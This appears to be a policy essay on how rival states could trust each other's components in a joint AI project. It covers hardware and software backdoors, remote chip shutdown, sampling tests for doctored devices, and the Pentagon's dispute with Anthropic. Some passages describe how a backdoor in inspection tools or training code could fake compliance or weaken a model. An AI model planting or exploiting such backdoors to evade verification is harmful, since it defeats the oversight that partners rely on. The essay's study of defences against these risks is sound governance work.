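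The United States paid small carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, finalised the programme in 2021, the stated fear was "a serious risk that this equipment may be manipulated", according to TelecomLead's *FCC votes to finalize program to replace Huawei equipment in U.S networks*. Congress had provided $1.9 billion, but carriers' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC could at first cover only about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. It borrowed the missing $3.08 billion in March 2025.

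By June 2026, more than six years after Congress set up the programme, carriers had finished 53 of the 126 projects for companies with no more than two million customers, up from 13 six months earlier. Most of the others received extra time. Carriers blamed the delays on a shortage of money, late deliveries, a lack of workers and bad weather. They could buy similar equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, but a member of an AI project that came to distrust a part with no substitute would have to keep using it or stop work.

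China raised a similar worry about American chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export controls, and Washington had allowed sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. Citing American AI experts, the regulator claimed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking them and shutting them down remotely. It also noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

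The dispute is imperfect evidence that China feared the chips, since Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. But in a joint project, China would have to accept by treaty the features it had accused Nvidia of hiding. The sealed chips that Aarne and Petrie propose could stop working when their approvals expired and might have to report their approximate location. China would probably consider this only if it could check the design and if American chips also needed its approval to keep working.

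The US government has applied the same reasoning to an American company. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

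The majority accepted that the fear was reasonable but did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin had struck down the other designation in August. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and described the government's record as "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

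Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whichever side wins, the Pentagon has treated Anthropic's influence over Claude as a danger, even though the company is subject to American courts and had stated its restrictions openly. A rival state's company would start with much less trust. Software also changes quickly. At a hearing in May, Katsas said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A magnet doesn't change after inspection, but members would have to repeat their inspection for each new model or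 software update.

### Leaks and break-ins

Dividing the work can leak technology even when everyone behaves well, because partners need to know enough about each other's parts to make them fit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. The best-known AI example is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a now widely used design that made it practical to train much deeper models. Microsoft trained future competitors but also gained a great deal from their research. Rival governments would find that exchange harder to accept, because they care more than companies do about who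 is ahead.

Whether division makes theft easier depends on what each site holds. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one site, and that the attempts are independent. If nine countries each keep a full copy of the weights, the chance that the thief gets one in a year is

$$1 - 0.98^9 \approx 0.17,$$

or about 17%. If each country holds a different piece and the thief needs all nine, success becomes very unlikely. Sabotage is different. An attacker who can damage any one of nine essential parts can stop the project, so the figure is 17% again even when no site has the whole model. Interlocking therefore protects secrets better than it protects the schedule.

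### What rivals can share at acceptable risk

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals such as the United States and China could do together. They assess four areas of research for the risk that joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone, help a rival more than one's own country, reveal national secrets, or give a rival an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor.

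| Area | Example | Main worry | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's defences, or a partner hides a backdoor in the tool | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | States shape the rules to suit their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Partners use it for their own ends or tamper with it | More difficult |
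| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities also improve it | More difficult |

These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues do not think states should avoid the harder areas. Verification rates well mainly because it can be limited to checking claims both sides already know about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft before takeoff. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

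An interlocked AI project would go far beyond this. It would share infrastructure on an enormous scale, and its whole purpose would be to advance capabilities, which Bucknall and colleagues count as a risk. Their findings suggest that rivals could first build the locks and inspection tools together, then pool chips and models only if that went well. However, a backdoor would be most valuable in the inspection tools, since a partner could use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

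### Making a part that both sides can trust

Aarne and Petrie suggest that reviewing a finished design may not be enough for rivals to trust the small security processor inside each sealed chip, or the casing around it, because a skilled designer can hide a weakness that reviewers will miss. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with two American encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two published constants to produce random numbers for secret keys. Whoever chose the constants could have given them a hidden relationship that made it possible to predict later numbers from a short sample of earlier ones, and nobody else could have proved that the relationship existed. American authorities withdrew the standard in 2014.

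The other standard, DES, dates from the 1970s, and for years cryptographers were suspicious of some unexplained tables in it. Researchers later found that the tables made the cipher stronger against an attack that was not yet public when DES was designed. Unexplained choices can damage trust even when they are harmless. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest designing sensitive parts jointly and from scratch, with a written justification for every choice, so that any choice without a stated purpose would stand out. This would be slow, and engineers from each side would learn how the other thinks about security, but a lock reveals less about a country's AI than its training code would.

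If rival blocs can't design a processor together, each could make its own to the same specification. The device would run everything through both processors and lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had the same one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. The component that compares the outputs would still need protection, perhaps from nested casings, each made by a different bloc.

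Duplication would raise security costs. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rise from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip, so a project buying $100 billion of chips would spend $10 billion on protecting them instead of $5 billion. They do not think this would make the plan unworkable. A more serious drawback is that either bloc could disable every device, as it could if both had to sign approvals. Here it would do so by making its own processor give wrong answers.

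Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc make the casings for the other's chips, so that American chips, for example, would sit in Chinese casings. Each maker would want its casings to be as hard to open as possible, because they would be guarding against the chips' owner. A maker might leave itself a secret way in, but that would be of little use if the owner kept the maker away from the chips. This exchange would not work for the security processor, because its maker could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other side's chips remotely.

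### Testing a sample

A good design doesn't help if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie would put representatives of each bloc inside the factories, have someone other than the manufacturer test every processor, and send finished devices to customers at random so that nobody could arrange to receive a doctored batch. They would also test a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000 much more harshly. Engineers would try to break into these devices, check that the devices disabled themselves in response, and photograph some of the chips in fine detail to compare them with the design.

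If testers examine a share $p$ of all devices and an attacker has slipped in $n$ bad ones, the chance that at least one bad device ends up in the sample is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.001 and $n$ at 1,000, each bad device has a 99.9% chance of escaping, and all 1,000 escape with a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The sample therefore catches the batch about 63% of the time. (Aarne and Petrie mislabel the formula as the chance that none is sampled, but their 63% is correct.)

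| Bad devices | Chance of catching at least one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one, testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that testers recognise every bad device they test. If they miss half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 drops from 63% to 39%.

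Sampling would therefore do much more to stop secret training than to stop model theft, since one doctored chip might be enough to steal a model. It also suits parts that factories make by the thousand. A project would have too few lithography machines to take apart a sample of them, and testing a sample of one-off parts, like the magnets that ITER's members built, would be pointless.

### Duplicates and breakout

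States can more easily trust parts they make themselves, but having a backup also reduces their partner's leverage. NASA's cancelled propulsion module, for example, would have reduced Russia's leverage over the space station. Suppose China supplied the project's power equipment and the United States feared that Beijing could switch it off remotely. Washington could insist on a second production line at home, partly as a standard for checking the Chinese equipment. That would make it easier for the United States to break away later, because it could expand an existing factory instead of starting a new one.

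This matters less for the security processors. They restrain the chips and do none of the training, so a defector would have no use for them. A defector that could make its own processor still could not unlock chips that also needed the other bloc's, and would have to break into the casings or replace the chips. The project could therefore duplicate the security processors without greatly shortening any member's rebuild time, but it should avoid duplicating the machines and materials that members need to make AI chips.

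The best parts to assign to rival states are those that are easy to check and hard to make. A laboratory can measure the purity of a refined metal without knowing how to refine it. Factories make memory chips in large numbers, so buyers can test a sample, although they might miss a subtle flaw. Training code is harder to check, since a few altered lines among millions could weaken a model or leave a way into it.

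The model may be the hardest part to check. At the May hearing, Katsas and another judge raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque, even though the Pentagon had been using it under contract for some time. If one country trained the joint model, its partners would want their own engineers to observe the training, and any engineer who understood it well enough to detect sabotage would also know how to repeat the training at home.
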